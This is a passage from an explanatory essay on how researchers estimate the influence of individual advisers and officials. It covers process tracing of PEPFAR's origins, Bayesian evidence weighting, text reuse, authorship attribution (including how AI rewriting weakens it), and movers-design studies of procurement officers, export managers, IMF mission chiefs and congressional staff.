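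The hardest rival explanation to assess is that someone else would have proposed treatment if Dybul hadn't. Dybul himself says that others had already built the Ugandan, Malawian and Botswanan programmes, and that his team's contribution was to recognise that they could grow. The White House also consulted outside doctors who were treating patients in Haiti and Uganda, and any of them could have suggested it. On the other hand, after an AIDS conference in 2000, Fauci had answered a similar request from Vice President Gore with a plan for research infrastructure in Africa, which went nowhere. And once Bush had announced PEPFAR, the US aid agency, USAID, offered to hand over all the treatment work because its officials didn't believe it could be done. A replacement from USAID might well have proposed prevention alone. It is therefore fairly plausible that treatment would have come later or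 on a smaller scale without Dybul, though this evidence again comes from him.

The plan also changed after it left the staff. Dybul remembers a first bill of about eight pages. A House committee added a rule reserving a third of the prevention money for promoting abstinence and fidelity, which the original had not singled out. He recalls furious Republicans calling the plan dead on arrival, while Lefkowitz, in the Miller Center's *Interview with Jay Lefkowitz* (2019), remembers two Democratic senators, Joe Biden and John Kerry, as the main obstacle. They may have dealt with different offices or be describing different months. In any case, Dybul's proposals match the January announcement more closely than the law.

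### How evaluators adapt the method

Foundations and aid agencies want to know whether their money changed a policy, and they usually need an answer soon. John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis for this purpose. His 2008 brief *Contribution Analysis* divides the method into six steps.

The evaluator begins by specifying the cause and effect to examine and how much certainty the client needs. Suppose a foundation pays for an engineer to spend two years in a transport ministry, and the ministry then tightens its rules on bridge inspections. The evaluator might ask whether the engineer's work contributed to the new rules. The next step is to set out a theory of change, a chain of events through which the engineer could have contributed, together with the assumptions behind each link and the risks to it. In this chain, the engineer might show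 that inspectors are missing a type of crack, her director might believe her, and the minister might then agree to pay for more inspections.

In the third step, the evaluator gathers existing evidence on each link and on other possible causes, such as a recent bridge collapse. He then writes a contribution story, an account of how the change happened, and looks for its weak points. If nobody can show that the minister saw the engineer's findings, he seeks more evidence on that link by asking for the briefing papers or interviewing the minister's private secretary. Finally, he revises the story, and he may repeat the last few steps several times.

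Mayne considered a claim of contribution reasonable if the theory of change was plausible, the activities took place, the evidence supported the expected chain of events, and the evaluator had accounted for other influences. This standard is practical but includes no method for weighing a given interview or memo, so two people could reach different conclusions about the bridge rules from the same file.

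Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce tried to fix this in *Process Tracing and Bayesian Updating for Impact Evaluation* (2017). Their method, contribution tracing, requires a claim specific enough to be wrong, such as "the ministry added the crack test because of the engineer's March report" rather than "the engineer contributed to better bridge policy". For each piece of evidence, the evaluator estimates the chance of finding it if the claim is true and the chance if the claim is false, preferably before looking for it. Befani and Stedman-Bryce suggest a "contribution trial", in which people with a stake in the evaluation argue over these estimates as they might in court. Evaluators often start with a neutral 50% belief in the claim. The memo in the earlier example would raise that to 86%, but would raise a starting belief of 20% only to 60%.

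Outcome harvesting, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau and Heather Britt set out in *Outcome Harvesting* (2012), works backwards from observed changes. They intended it for programmes whose results were hard to predict. Evaluators collect changes in what people or organisations do, write down how the programme may have contributed to each, and ask independent people who know about the change whether the description is right. This could reveal something useful the engineer did that nobody had planned, such as persuading a neighbouring ministry to share its data. It is less good at finding her failures, because it starts from changes that occurred.

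Michael Quinn Patton's *Advocacy Impact Evaluation* (2008) describes the evaluation of a campaign that foundations funded as a final push to influence a single US Supreme Court decision. The evaluators used the philosopher Michael Scriven's elimination method, listing the possible causes of the outcome and ruling out those that didn't fit the evidence. They reviewed what the campaign had done, interviewed participants and knowledgeable outsiders, and analysed the Court's decision. They concluded that the campaign had "contributed significantly". Their evidence was probably weakest on how the justices responded to the campaign, since the justices deliberate in private. The evaluators' conclusion also leaves open whether the Court would have decided differently without the campaign.

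### Objections and replies

One complaint about the Bayesian version is that researchers make up the probabilities. If the chance of finding the aide's memo when she wasn't decisive is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the memo raises the probability that she was decisive from 20% to only 33%. Someone who starts at 5% and accepts the original estimates for the memo ends at 24%. Precise figures can make a guess look like a measurement, and a researcher who wants a particular answer can usually choose numbers that produce it.

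The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman accept part of this in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017). They worked through the evidence from Fairfield's own study of a Chilean tax reform and concluded that the probabilities in such cases can't be specified unambiguously. They still think writing them down is useful, because it shows where people disagree. Two historians of PEPFAR might find that they agree about the August paper but differ over how likely Rice was to have discussed mass treatment in May. They could then read her memo. Without the numbers, each would probably have made similar guesses but left them unstated.

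Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs reply differently in *Mixing Methods* (2015), which combines detailed evidence from a few cases with data on many, so that the larger set can help establish how strong a clue is. For example, if researchers already knew who had been decisive for 50 provisions, they could count how often those people had left memos. In *Integrated Inferences* (2023), Humphreys and Jacobs derive the strength of a clue from an explicit causal model, which other researchers can inspect and change. Both approaches seem better than choosing 0.6 and 0.1 arbitrarily. However, researchers then have to justify the model and the other cases, and there is no set of 50 provisions for which everyone agrees who was decisive.

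Treating related evidence as independent may do more damage than a poor guess. Suppose that five colleagues praise the aide after the researcher has found the memo, and that praise is again 0.9 likely if she was decisive and 0.7 likely if she was not. If each colleague formed a separate opinion, the researcher's belief that she was decisive should rise from 60% to 84%. If four of them are repeating what the fifth told them, it should rise only to 66%. Fairfield and Charman recommend judging each new item given everything the researcher already knows. The researcher would then ask how likely the second colleague was to praise her after hearing the first. If he would have done so whether or not she was decisive, his praise adds no evidence.

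The designers of PEPFAR created this problem for the White House. Before approving the plan, White House aides asked to question outside experts without Dybul and Fauci in the room, and told the two men not to reveal what the meeting was about. Dybul and Fauci took the experts to dinner the night before and told them everything, including what they were likely to be asked and how to respond. The experts may have been sincere, since most had run treatment programmes themselves, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. The one expert whom Cleveland had added to the list raised many doubts and sent her a ten-page email about them. Historians face a milder version of the problem with the Miller Center's *Interview 1 with Joshua Bolten* (2019). Its title page shows that Kristen Silverberg, an aide who had worked on the plan, was present, so her later recollections and his are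 not fully independent.

Researchers also tend to pick cases that turned out well. They interview people about PEPFAR because it was enormous and worked. Hardly anyone has asked who wrote the research plan for Gore, although its author may have been just as able. This selection can distort the starting belief as well as the interviews. If a researcher bases his 20% on books about successful policies, it is probably too high for an ordinary aide.

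Even good evidence that a person contributed may not show that they made the difference. The memo in the earlier example is strong evidence that the aide supplied the wording, but she would have left the same memo even if the likeliest other candidate for her job would have supplied it too. Suppose the researcher starts out 20% sure that she was decisive, 20% sure that she supplied the wording but another hire would have done the same, and 60% sure that the wording came from someone else. The probability of finding the memo is 0.6 if she supplied the wording and 0.1 if she didn't. After he finds it, the three figures become 40%, 40% and 20%. He should now be 80% sure that the wording was hers, up from 40%, but the memo doesn't help him judge whether she was replaceable. The 60% figure in the earlier example was too high if easily replaceable aides also write such memos.

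Humphreys and Jacobs build this distinction into their method by separating cases in which a cause produced the outcome from "destined" cases, in which the outcome would have happened regardless. A clue helps to tell them apart only if it is more likely in one than in the other. An aide's own files will contain few such clues. The researcher would do better to find out what the runner-up for the aide's job was recommending at the time, or what happened to similar clauses while the aide was on leave.

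## Comparing drafts, texts and stated preferences

Tracing one clause through emails and interviews can take months. Comparing documents is faster, and software can repeat the comparison for thousands of laws. Christensen proposes three ways to do it: measuring how much of what an expert wanted ended up in the policy, searching the policy for passages from her reports, and counting how often policy documents cite her. He was thinking of bodies that publish their views, such as advisory commissions. The methods are harder to apply to policy staff, who mostly don't publish theirs.

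### Preference attainment

Preference attainment is how closely a final decision matches what an actor wanted at the start. To measure it, a researcher needs one document that states the actor's position, such as an advisory report, and another that states the decision, such as a government white paper. The researcher scores both on the same scale, by hand or with software that compares their vocabulary with that of texts whose positions are known. The distance between the two scores is the measure of preference attainment.

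Suppose a whistleblower law must set a deadline for agencies to answer complaints. The offices involved ask for anything from 30 to 180 days, and the law sets 90. An aide who asked for 30 days missed by 60 out of a possible 150, so her attainment is 1 − 60/150 = 60%. Another aide asked for 90 days in a memo and scores 100%. But suppose the deadline would have been 180 days if the first aide hadn't persuaded the agency to accept a shorter one, while the second was on leave throughout and nobody read her memo. Then the first aide halved the deadline, yet she scores lower than an aide who had no effect on it.

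Christensen accepts that a match may reflect the influence of other people who wanted the same thing. Recording what everyone else wanted helps, since an aide who gets her way against opposition is less likely to have been lucky. Stated positions can also mislead. An aide who would be happy with 60 days may ask for 30 because she expects to compromise, or she may be stating her boss's position rather than her own.

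### Shared wording and citations

Text reuse analysis searches advisory documents and policy documents for sequences of words that appear in both, much as plagiarism software does. It produces a list of matching passages and often a similarity score. A common score is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of distinct items that two texts share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. Unlike preference attainment, text reuse analysis doesn't require the researcher to know beforehand which decision a piece of advice was meant for.

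Suppose a staffer's draft from March contains 400 different five-word sequences, the matching section of a law passed in December contains 500, and 300 appear in both. The Jaccard coefficient is 300 ÷ (400 + 500 − 300) = 50%, and the researcher might conclude that most of the section came from her draft. He then finds a model bill that an interest group sent to every office on the committee in January. It contains 285 of the 300 shared sequences. The staffer copied the model bill, and whoever wrote the law may have done the same without seeing her draft. Only the other 15 shared sequences could have started with her, although they could matter a great deal if they extend the law to contractors.

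The researcher therefore needs to collect every plausible source and date each one. Differences from the model bill are more useful than similarities to it. If the staffer's draft and the law both contain a wrong cross-reference that isn't in the model bill, one was probably copied from the other, or both were copied from a later text that the researcher hasn't found.

Exact matching also misses reworded ideas. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) addresses this with a classifier that sorts pairs of legislative passages into five classes, using 4,721 hand-labelled pairs. Such a tool could help show that bills that look different came from the same policy idea and political interest. But even a correct match can fail to show influence. Christensen points out that governments copy undisputed background descriptions and sometimes copy a proposal in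 order to reject it.

Citation analysis uses the references in policy documents to count how often each source is cited or to measure how central it is in a citation network. Christensen and Stine Hesstvedt used citations in white papers to compare the influence of more than 600 expert commissions. Governments may cite a report because it persuaded them, because they want to look well informed, or because they are rejecting its advice. Large counts are less sensitive to these differences in motive than single citations. The method is of little use for most policy staff, since hardly anyone cites internal memos, but it suits the minority who sign published reports.

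### Identifying a writer by common words

Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote an unsigned text. It usually relies on function words such as "the", "by" and "which", because how often people use them depends more on habit than on subject. Researchers count these words in each candidate's known writing and check whose usage is closest to that of the unsigned text. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used this method to attribute the disputed *Federalist Papers* to James Madison rather than Alexander Hamilton. One clue was "upon", which Hamilton used far more often than Madison.

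Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Judicial Ghostwriting*, used function words to study how much US Supreme Court justices rely on their clerks to write opinions, which is a separate question from whether clerks affect how justices vote. Clerks are mostly recent law graduates who stay for a year, so a justice who lets them write should have a less consistent style. Rosenthal and Yoon counted 63 function words in signed majority opinions from the Court's whole history and gave each justice a variability score. A score of about 1 would mean that the words' frequencies differed between opinions only by chance.

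Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote his opinions in longhand, had the lowest score, 1.78. Sandra Day O'Connor had the highest of any justice since 1900, 3.85. The Court's overall score rose from 2.59 in the 1920s, under Chief Justice Taft, to 3.59 in 2005–2009, under Chief Justice Roberts. As a check, Rosenthal and Yoon scored two appeals judges known for writing their own opinions, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, who got 2.60 and 2.42. They concluded that justices increasingly rely on clerks, but acknowledged that some justices may have a more variable style and that a clerk may learn to imitate a justice's writing.

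The length of the opinions may explain much of the pattern. If a judge's style varies at all from one opinion to the next, this score tends to rise with length, because real differences are easier to distinguish from chance in a long text. The average majority opinion grew from 1,851 words under Taft to 4,261 under Roberts. O'Connor's averaged 4,878 words and Posner's 2,714. A crude correction is to subtract 1 from each score and divide by the average length in thousands of words. This gives 0.58 for O'Connor and 0.59 for Posner, so the difference between them nearly disappears. Rosenthal and Yoon were puzzled that three justices had lower scores in their dissents. Length could explain this too, because dissents are usually shorter. Clerks probably do write more than they used to, since Chief Justice Rehnquist said that his clerks wrote the first draft in almost all cases, but the scores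 are weaker evidence of this than they seem.

*Ghostwriters on the court?* (Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman, 2002) came closer to measuring individual staff by looking for clerks' styles in the first drafts that Justices Lewis Powell and Thurgood Marshall circulated in the 1985 term. Marshall's clerks were easier to identify than Powell's. This fits reports that Marshall left most of the writing to his clerks, while Powell and several clerks worked on each opinion together. Most policy offices probably work more like Powell's, which would make individual staff harder to identify from their drafts.

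### Who writes the WTO's rulings?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles disputes between governments through three-person panels, assisted by lawyers from its permanent secretariat. Many panellists are current or former trade diplomats with other jobs. The rulings are issued in the panellists' names, but *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity* (Pauwelyn and Pelc, 2022) tested who writes them. It used disputes from the WTO's first decade, because the WTO later stopped naming the staff on each case, and analysed only the legal reasoning in each ruling.

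They first compared the rulings with one another, in 5,146 pairs. A shared staff member accounted for about three times as much similarity as a shared panellist. Once they allowed for the type of dispute and the countries involved, shared staff still made a detectable difference, but shared panellists did not.

Pauwelyn and Pelc then built a profile of each candidate's writing from academic articles the candidate had written alone. They measured how often a ruling was closer to that profile than to the others, using single words, pairs of words, and strings of three or four characters. Of the 69 tests that gave a definite answer, 62 pointed to a member of staff. Several tests could cover the same ruling, so the results are not independent. But in another 1,248 tests on people who had not worked on the ruling, the method wrongly named them only 1.4% of the time. That makes it unlikely that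 staff matched the rulings merely because they write like trade lawyers.

This is good evidence that staff wrote most of the text, at least where the panel's chair and the lead staff member had both published enough to compare. How much staff decided is less clear. Pauwelyn and Pelc argue that writing and deciding are hard to separate, partly because later panels rely on the wording of earlier rulings. A reply, *Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, objects that these tests detect style rather than substance, so they can't show whose ideas a ruling contains or how staff and panellists reached it.

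The objection is correct about the tests. They would point to the lawyer who wrote up the panellists' decision even if she had argued for the other side, and they can't provide the replacement comparison. But this doesn't show that staff have little influence. Before the panellists first discuss a case, the secretariat gives them an "issues paper" that sets out the facts, the legal questions and the relevant past rulings. Comparing these papers with the rulings would show how often panellists departed from the staff's framing, but only the panel and the secretariat see the papers.

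### Advice that leaves no text

Methods that rely on documents often credit the wrong person when advice is oral. Suppose a staffer phones the Senate's legislative counsel and explains how to cover contractors without new spending, and the counsel writes the clause. Text reuse and authorship attribution will both point to the counsel. If the staffer instead talks her boss out of a clause, comparing successive drafts may show when it disappeared, but not who asked for the deletion.

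The missing advice is also unlikely to be a random sample. Officials who know that their memos may become public have a reason to give sensitive advice in person, and governments keep some written advice secret for decades. Studies of documents therefore probably overestimate the influence of staff who work on technical or uncontroversial matters and underestimate the influence of those who work on disputed ones.

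### Drafting with language models

Language models have made authorship tests less reliable. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained attribution software on people's own writing, then tested it on messages rewritten by AI. In one of their sources, a collection of work emails from the energy company Enron, their more style-sensitive program picked the right writer out of 20 for 71% of the original emails, but for only about 19% after the AI had rewritten them for clarity and professionalism. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time. Accuracy fell far less when the AI corrected only grammar and spelling, but most of the drop remained when it was asked to preserve the author's voice.

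In a test with 20 bloggers, Malik and Awan could identify every writer from eight original posts, but with rewritten posts, accuracy levelled off at around 50% even with more text.

In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three reduced the proportion of function words, which authorship tests rely on. When he tried to match each rewrite to its original by style, he succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, against 0.3% by chance. Policy memos may have less personal style to lose than personal stories do.

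News articles were an exception in Malik and Awan's tests. Rewriting them barely affected the style-sensitive program's accuracy, because each journalist covered a particular subject and the program could identify the writer by it. A staffer who handles only fisheries might be recognisable in the same way, but so would anyone who replaced her.

A researcher may not be able to tell which memos an AI has rewritten. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found that a few features consistently separated AI-generated text from human writing across eight models, but were much less effective at picking out human writing that an AI had edited.

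Language models also make new tests of authorship possible. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on the books of each of eight authors, and found that each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method is hard to apply to policy staff, because few of them leave behind that much writing that is certainly theirs.

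Text reuse analysis is probably less reliable too. An AI system can reword a memo so thoroughly that no long sequence of words survives. Two offices that ask the same system for a whistleblower clause may also get similar wording without any contact, as if they had copied the same model bill. An office's prompts and early drafts, if it keeps them, may be better evidence of what a staffer contributed than the final text.

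## Following officials from one post to another

Some employers record results, such as the price of a purchase or the conditions on a loan, under the name of the official responsible. When an official changes posts, researchers can check whether the results change too. The movers design is a statistical method that uses such moves to separate the effect of a person from that of an office. It comes from labour economics, where John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis used it in 1999 to separate the effects of workers and firms on wages.

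### How the method works

The basic equation is:

outcome = official effect + office effect + period effect + error

The official effect is a fixed effect, the constant amount by which one official raises or lowers the outcome wherever she works. The office effect is the equivalent for an office, whoever works there. The period effect covers changes that affect every office at once, such as inflation, and the error covers everything else.

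Suppose official 1 pays 100 for a box of paper in office A. She moves to office B and pays 106 for the same box, while official 2, who also buys for office B, pays 112. Official 2 pays 12 more than official 1 paid in office A. Official 1 pays 6 more after moving, so half of that gap comes from the office, which may be far from any supplier. The other half comes from the officials, because they pay different prices in the same office.

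This assumes that the price of paper is otherwise stable. Suppose official 2 paid 112 in the first year, official 1 replaced him in the second, and prices everywhere rose by 4. Researchers could learn the size of that rise from officials who stayed in the same post. Official 2 would then have paid 116 in the second year, 10 more than official 1. The officials now account for 10 of the original gap of 12, and the office for only 2.

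Real studies combine thousands of such comparisons, usually in logarithms so that the effects can be read as percentages. They need enough officials to change posts to link the offices. If nobody moves between two groups of offices, researchers can't tell whether one group pays more because of its buyers or because of where it is. The basic equation also assumes that an official has the same effect everywhere, so a buyer who saves 6% for a hospital is assumed to save 6% for a school.

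The most disputed assumption is that postings are unrelated to coming changes in an office's prices. Able officials can work in good offices without biasing the estimates, because the office effect accounts for an office's permanent features. But if headquarters sends able officials to offices where prices are about to fall anyway, researchers will wrongly credit the officials with the fall.

An official effect compares a person with others who do the same job. That makes it closer to the replacement comparison than to the vacancy comparison, although the most likely replacement may not be an average official.

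### Able and less able officials

Russian public bodies buy ordinary goods such as boots and medicines through online auctions. A procurement officer prepares the tender, leads a small committee that decides which suppliers qualify, and runs the auction. The lowest approved bidder gets the contract. Some officers buy for several organisations and others change jobs, so on average each works with about five schools, hospitals or other bodies. Officers' performance is unusually easy to compare because their task is to pay as little as possible within the rules.

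Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, used data on 16 million of these purchases from 2011 to 2016. They used software to sort the goods into narrow categories based on the text of the contracts, so that an officer who bought better boots would not look like one who overpaid. They then compared the prices each organisation paid before and after it changed officers, judging each officer by the prices she got for other organisations at about the same time. Organisations that switched from an officer in the most expensive quarter of officers to one in the cheapest quarter paid 18% less on average. Prices dropped when the officer changed and had not been falling beforehand. Switches in the other direction raised prices by a similar amount.

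Best and colleagues report that officers and organisations together account for 39% of the variation in prices for the same goods. Officers alone account for 21% and organisations alone for 26%. These figures are easy to misread because they are ratios of standard deviations, which don't add up. Researchers more often report shares of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The part of log prices due to officers and organisations has a standard deviation of 0.489, and log prices themselves have one of 1.280, so the joint share of the variance is:

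(0.489 ÷ 1.280)² ≈ 15%.

By the same arithmetic, officers account for about 4% of the variance and organisations for about 7%. The rest of the 15% arises because officers who pay low prices tend to work with organisations that also pay low prices. Best and colleagues could match medicines almost exactly. For these, their preferred method gives a joint figure of 20% instead of 39%, though they consider the method less reliable on that smaller sample.

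A 4% share of the variance can still be worth a lot of money. Best and colleagues estimate that bringing the worst quarter of officers up to the level of the 75th percentile would save 4.6% of annual procurement spending, or about $4 billion a year on a budget of $86 billion. The officers who paid less don't seem to have done so by accepting worse service, since they also tended to have fewer problems such as delays, cost overruns and renegotiated contracts.

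Officers who paid less tended to attract and admit more bidders. In one purchase of winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov, the officer disqualified a firm because its application didn't give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid close to the maximum price.

How much an officer mattered also depended on the rules. For part of each year, Russia favoured certain domestic goods by paying only 85% of the winning bid if the goods offered were foreign. On average this didn't raise prices, though it could have done so by putting off foreign firms. The preference cut prices by 12% for the least effective quarter of officers and by only 0.7% for the most effective quarter. Best and colleagues explain this by the number of bidders. Poor officers attract so few that the preference brings in domestic firms that would otherwise have stayed away, while good officers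 already have enough competition. The rule therefore narrowed the gap between good and bad officers even if nobody became better at the job, so an official's measured effect under one policy may be a poor guide to her effect under another.

Barteska and Lee (2024), in *Bureaucrats and the Korean Export Miracle*, studied officials with a broader task than buying boots, the managers of South Korea's export promotion offices in 87 countries between 1965 and 2000. Each manager had a single target, Korean exports to the host country, and moved on about every three years. Exports to a country rose by 38% in the ten years after an office opened there. Raising a manager's ability by one standard deviation increased exports by 37%. If ability follows a bell curve, about one manager in six is at least that much better than average. The updated version, *Personnel is policy (implementation)* (Barteska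 and Lee, 2025), gives the same 38% and 37% figures.

The first figure is a kind of vacancy comparison, since it compares having an office with having none, and the second is closer to a replacement comparison. Barteska and Lee conclude that an office achieved nothing under a manager one standard deviation below average. This conclusion is approximate, because it comes from subtracting one uncertain estimate from another.

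The better managers seem to have been better at passing on market information. Under them, Korean exports of a product rose more when the host country's demand for it grew.

### Officials with different preferences

Buyers and export managers differ mainly in how well they do what their employer wants, but policy staff may also differ in what they want. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, looked for differences in aims among staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies. A mission chief leads the small team that negotiates and drafts a country's conditions, typically for two or three years before moving to another country. The Fund's board has to approve the conditions but rarely redrafts them.

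Lang and colleagues tracked 835 mission chiefs between 1980 and 2016 and coded whether each of 15,790 loan conditions limited public spending, raised taxes or expanded the role of markets. In their version of the equation, the outcome is the number of conditions and the borrowing countries are the offices. The equation explained 44% of the variation without the chiefs and 61% with them. That increase exaggerates the chiefs' importance, because adding so many separate effects to only 1,110 observations would improve the fit even if the chiefs made no difference.

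Lang and colleagues' main test avoids this problem by leaving out the country whose conditions they are predicting. For example, one chief was responsible for Jamaica, then Chile, then Argentina. To predict the number of conditions for Argentina, they used only how far the number in Jamaica and Chile had exceeded what was normal for the country and year. A chief whose record elsewhere was one standard deviation above average attached about 6% more conditions, or 2.2 extra. This estimate comes from the 198 chiefs who led at least three missions.

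Chiefs also affected what the conditions said. A one-standard-deviation difference in a chief's record on taxes elsewhere went with 12.7% more tax-raising conditions, and the corresponding figure for market-oriented conditions was 5.3%. Lang and colleagues found no effect on spending limits, or on conditions about debt and finance, which nearly every programme includes. They suggest that chiefs have the most freedom over conditions outside the Fund's standard toolkit.

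Haiti's loan programme suggests how much a change of chief could matter. In 2006, under a chief whom Lang and colleagues classify as left-leaning, it had no market-liberalising conditions. A right-leaning chief took over in 2007 and added five, all connected with privatising a port, an industrial park, a telephone company and a bank. Under the next chief, who was left-leaning, the programme had one such condition in 2008 and none in 2009. Lang and colleagues picked this case to illustrate their findings, so it adds little to the statistical evidence.

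The statistics show that chiefs differed consistently, but not why. A chief who attaches more conditions everywhere may have strong views about economic policy, or may just prefer to break reforms into smaller steps. Ideology is a better explanation for the differences over taxes and markets. Chiefs with degrees from economics departments on the US coasts, which tend to be friendlier to government intervention, attached fewer market-oriented conditions. They may have chosen those departments because they already held such views.

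Lang and colleagues expected chiefs to have less freedom when the borrower was an ally of the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder. They split the countries into two halves by how often they voted with the United States at the United Nations. The estimated effect of a chief's record was 0.115 log points, or about 12%, in the half that voted with it less (standard error 0.036), and 0.064 log points in the half that voted with it more (standard error 0.040). Only the first estimate is statistically significant, which usually requires an estimate about twice its standard error.

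This is weak evidence that chiefs had less influence over loans to allies. The two estimates differ by 0.051, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.054 if the halves are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The idea is still plausible, since a powerful government has more reason to intervene when it cares about the borrower.

### How officials get their postings

Lang and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that the Fund doesn't match chiefs to countries by their views. Earlier work by IMF insiders described appointments as depending mainly on bureaucratic matters, such as whether a candidate had reached the right stage of her career. Lang and colleagues also tested whether a country's past economic and political circumstances predicted the leanings of its next chief, and found no pattern.

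Clark, Dolan and Hanson (2025), in *Individuals in Institutions*, argue that international organisations assign staff more deliberately, sending their best people to their most important client countries because a government will put more effort into working with somebody it thinks can get things done. Governments can't easily observe ability, so they judge staff by signs of prestige, and managers choose staff with this in mind. Clark and colleagues collected the career histories of 431 IMF resident representatives, who live in the client country, and 3,643 World Bank project leaders. In both organisations, people with advanced degrees from elite economics departments were more likely to go to richer countries. At the IMF, the same was true of people from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and of people who had worked for Fortune 500 companies.

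Clark and colleagues also interviewed six current and former staff. A World Bank manager said he had recently placed an African project leader in an African country where ethnicity was a sensitive matter, but only after years of pushback. A former IMF representative said managers looked for experienced people for important countries such as South Africa and Nigeria.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different jobs and prestige is different from ideology. Prestige and ideology do overlap somewhat, since Clark and colleagues count Harvard among their elite departments, and Lang and colleagues found that chiefs with Harvard degrees attached fewer spending limits. If the Fund sends Harvard graduates to richer countries, those countries are probably also getting people who are more lenient about public spending. But this alone would not bias the estimates much,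 because the country effect already accounts for a country that consistently gets lighter conditions.

Barteska and Lee make the same point about South Korea, where the agency clearly took ability into account. Managers usually began in less important countries, and those whose exports disappointed were much less likely to get a second posting. This does not bias the estimates as long as the same countries stay important. The estimates would be biased if headquarters had sent able managers to countries where exports were about to take off.

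The fixed three-year terms make it possible to check for this. Suppose an able manager really adds 10% to exports, but headquarters sends her to a country where they were about to rise by 5% anyway. Exports rise by about 15% when she arrives. Three years later, when the boom is over and an average manager replaces her, they fall by only about 10%. Headquarters can choose where to send her, but her departure date is set in advance, so it is less likely to coincide with a change in the market. Barteska and Lee found that gaining and losing a good manager had effects of similar size, and that exports had not been on a different path before the change. The Russian study passed similar checks, although its officers found their own jobs instead of being assigned to them by a headquarters.

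The IMF estimates are more exposed to this problem. Suppose the Fund sends a chief who is an expert on privatisation wherever a government has just decided to sell its state companies. Her programmes in three countries all contain many privatisation conditions, so her record in two of them predicts the conditions in the third well, yet any other chief might have written the same ones. Leaving out the third country when measuring her record does not help, because the Fund chose her for the same reason each time. The country effect doesn't help either, because the government's decision is new. A test that uses past economic data might not detect the problem.

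There is some sign of such matching among resident representatives. Two of the three whom Clark and colleagues interviewed said that managers had encouraged them to apply because they were a good fit, which could mean that they spoke the language or had worked on similar countries. But whether a country voted with the United States at the United Nations or sat on the Security Council did not predict which representative it got. Managers seem to have responded more to a country's wealth, which changes slowly, than to its politics at the time. The 6% figure may therefore include some matching, but there is no good evidence that matching explains most of it.

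### From buyers to advisers

The IMF result is probably the most relevant to policy staff, because mission chiefs draft policy and someone else formally approves it. Lang and colleagues chose the Fund partly because they expected individual differences to be hard to find there. It has a strict hierarchy and common rules, and observers have compared the way it makes decisions internally to that of the Catholic Church. If officials in the same job produce consistently different policies even at the IMF, policy staff elsewhere probably aren't interchangeable.

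The size of the effect is much harder to apply to advisers. A mission chief's draft is usually accepted, while an adviser's recommendation may not be. If the IMF's board accepted only a third of the extra conditions that a demanding chief proposed, her 2.2 extra conditions would shrink to about 0.7. If it accepted only those it would have asked for anyway, her effect would be zero, however different her advice was from her colleagues'. But an adviser can also have more scope than these officials do. A procurement officer can't decide what the orphanage needs, whereas an adviser may persuade a minister to take up a problem he had never considered.

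Advisers also rarely meet the conditions the method needs. Barteska and Lee chose export managers partly because each had one measurable target. A minister's adviser may cover five subjects in a year, and her most useful contribution may be to stop a bad proposal, which leaves no number to compare. Advisers often follow their principal too. If a minister moves from health to transport and takes his adviser with him, researchers can't separate her effect from his. If she instead leaves for a minister who already shares her views, policies that minister would have adopted anyway can be mistaken for her influence.

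Another difficulty is that most advisers work with others. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't show how several people's leanings combine when they write together.

The method might still work for advisers who make regular, comparable recommendations. Suppose a ministry rotates its civil servants between regions, and each recommends a grant amount for every applicant before the minister decides. Researchers could measure how generous each civil servant's recommendations had been in other regions, then check whether the minister awarded larger grants in a region after a more generous civil servant arrived. If the recommended amounts rose but the grants did not, the civil servants would differ in their advice but have little influence on the minister.

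## Congressional offices, where the work is done in teams

No record shows what each congressional aide produced, so researchers look at how the output of whole offices varies with who works there. In the Russian procurement data, by contrast, auction records show what each officer paid.

### Members who share staff

In 2017, Montgomery and Nyhan reasoned that if staff matter, two members who have employed the same aide should be more alike than two otherwise similar members who haven't. For each two-year Congress from 1997 to 2010, they linked any two House members who had employed the same aide in that Congress or the two before it. Some of the shared aides were senior staff, such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors, and others were policy staff, such as legislative assistants.

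Montgomery and Nyhan measured what members achieved with the legislative effectiveness score, which was built by the political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman. It is based on the number of bills a member sponsors and how far each one gets, with more weight on important bills. The average score is 1. After allowing for seniority, committee posts and other characteristics, Montgomery and Nyhan found that a member's score was 0.043 points higher when the colleagues she was linked to through senior staff scored one point higher. The 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.10. When they added policy staff to the links, the estimate fell to 0.013, which could easily be chance. The pattern was reversed for voting records, where links through senior and policy staff together gave an estimate of 0.028 on a left-right scale and links through senior staff alone gave roughly zero.

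These effects are small. Effectiveness scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and 0.043 is roughly 3% of that. Montgomery and Nyhan illustrate a larger effect with the Congress of 2003–2004, when the link was much stronger (0.193) than in the other six. In that Congress, chairing a committee raised the chair's own score by 1.85 points and added another 0.44 through staff links to other members.

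Members who get a lot done may also simply hire from one another. To check for this, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at members who shared only junior staff, excluding staff who deal with constituents. Junior aides also choose offices that suit them, but they should have little effect on bills or votes. Sharing them made no detectable difference, with estimates of −0.016 for effectiveness and 0.006 for voting. The interval for voting includes 0.028, so the voting check is weaker.

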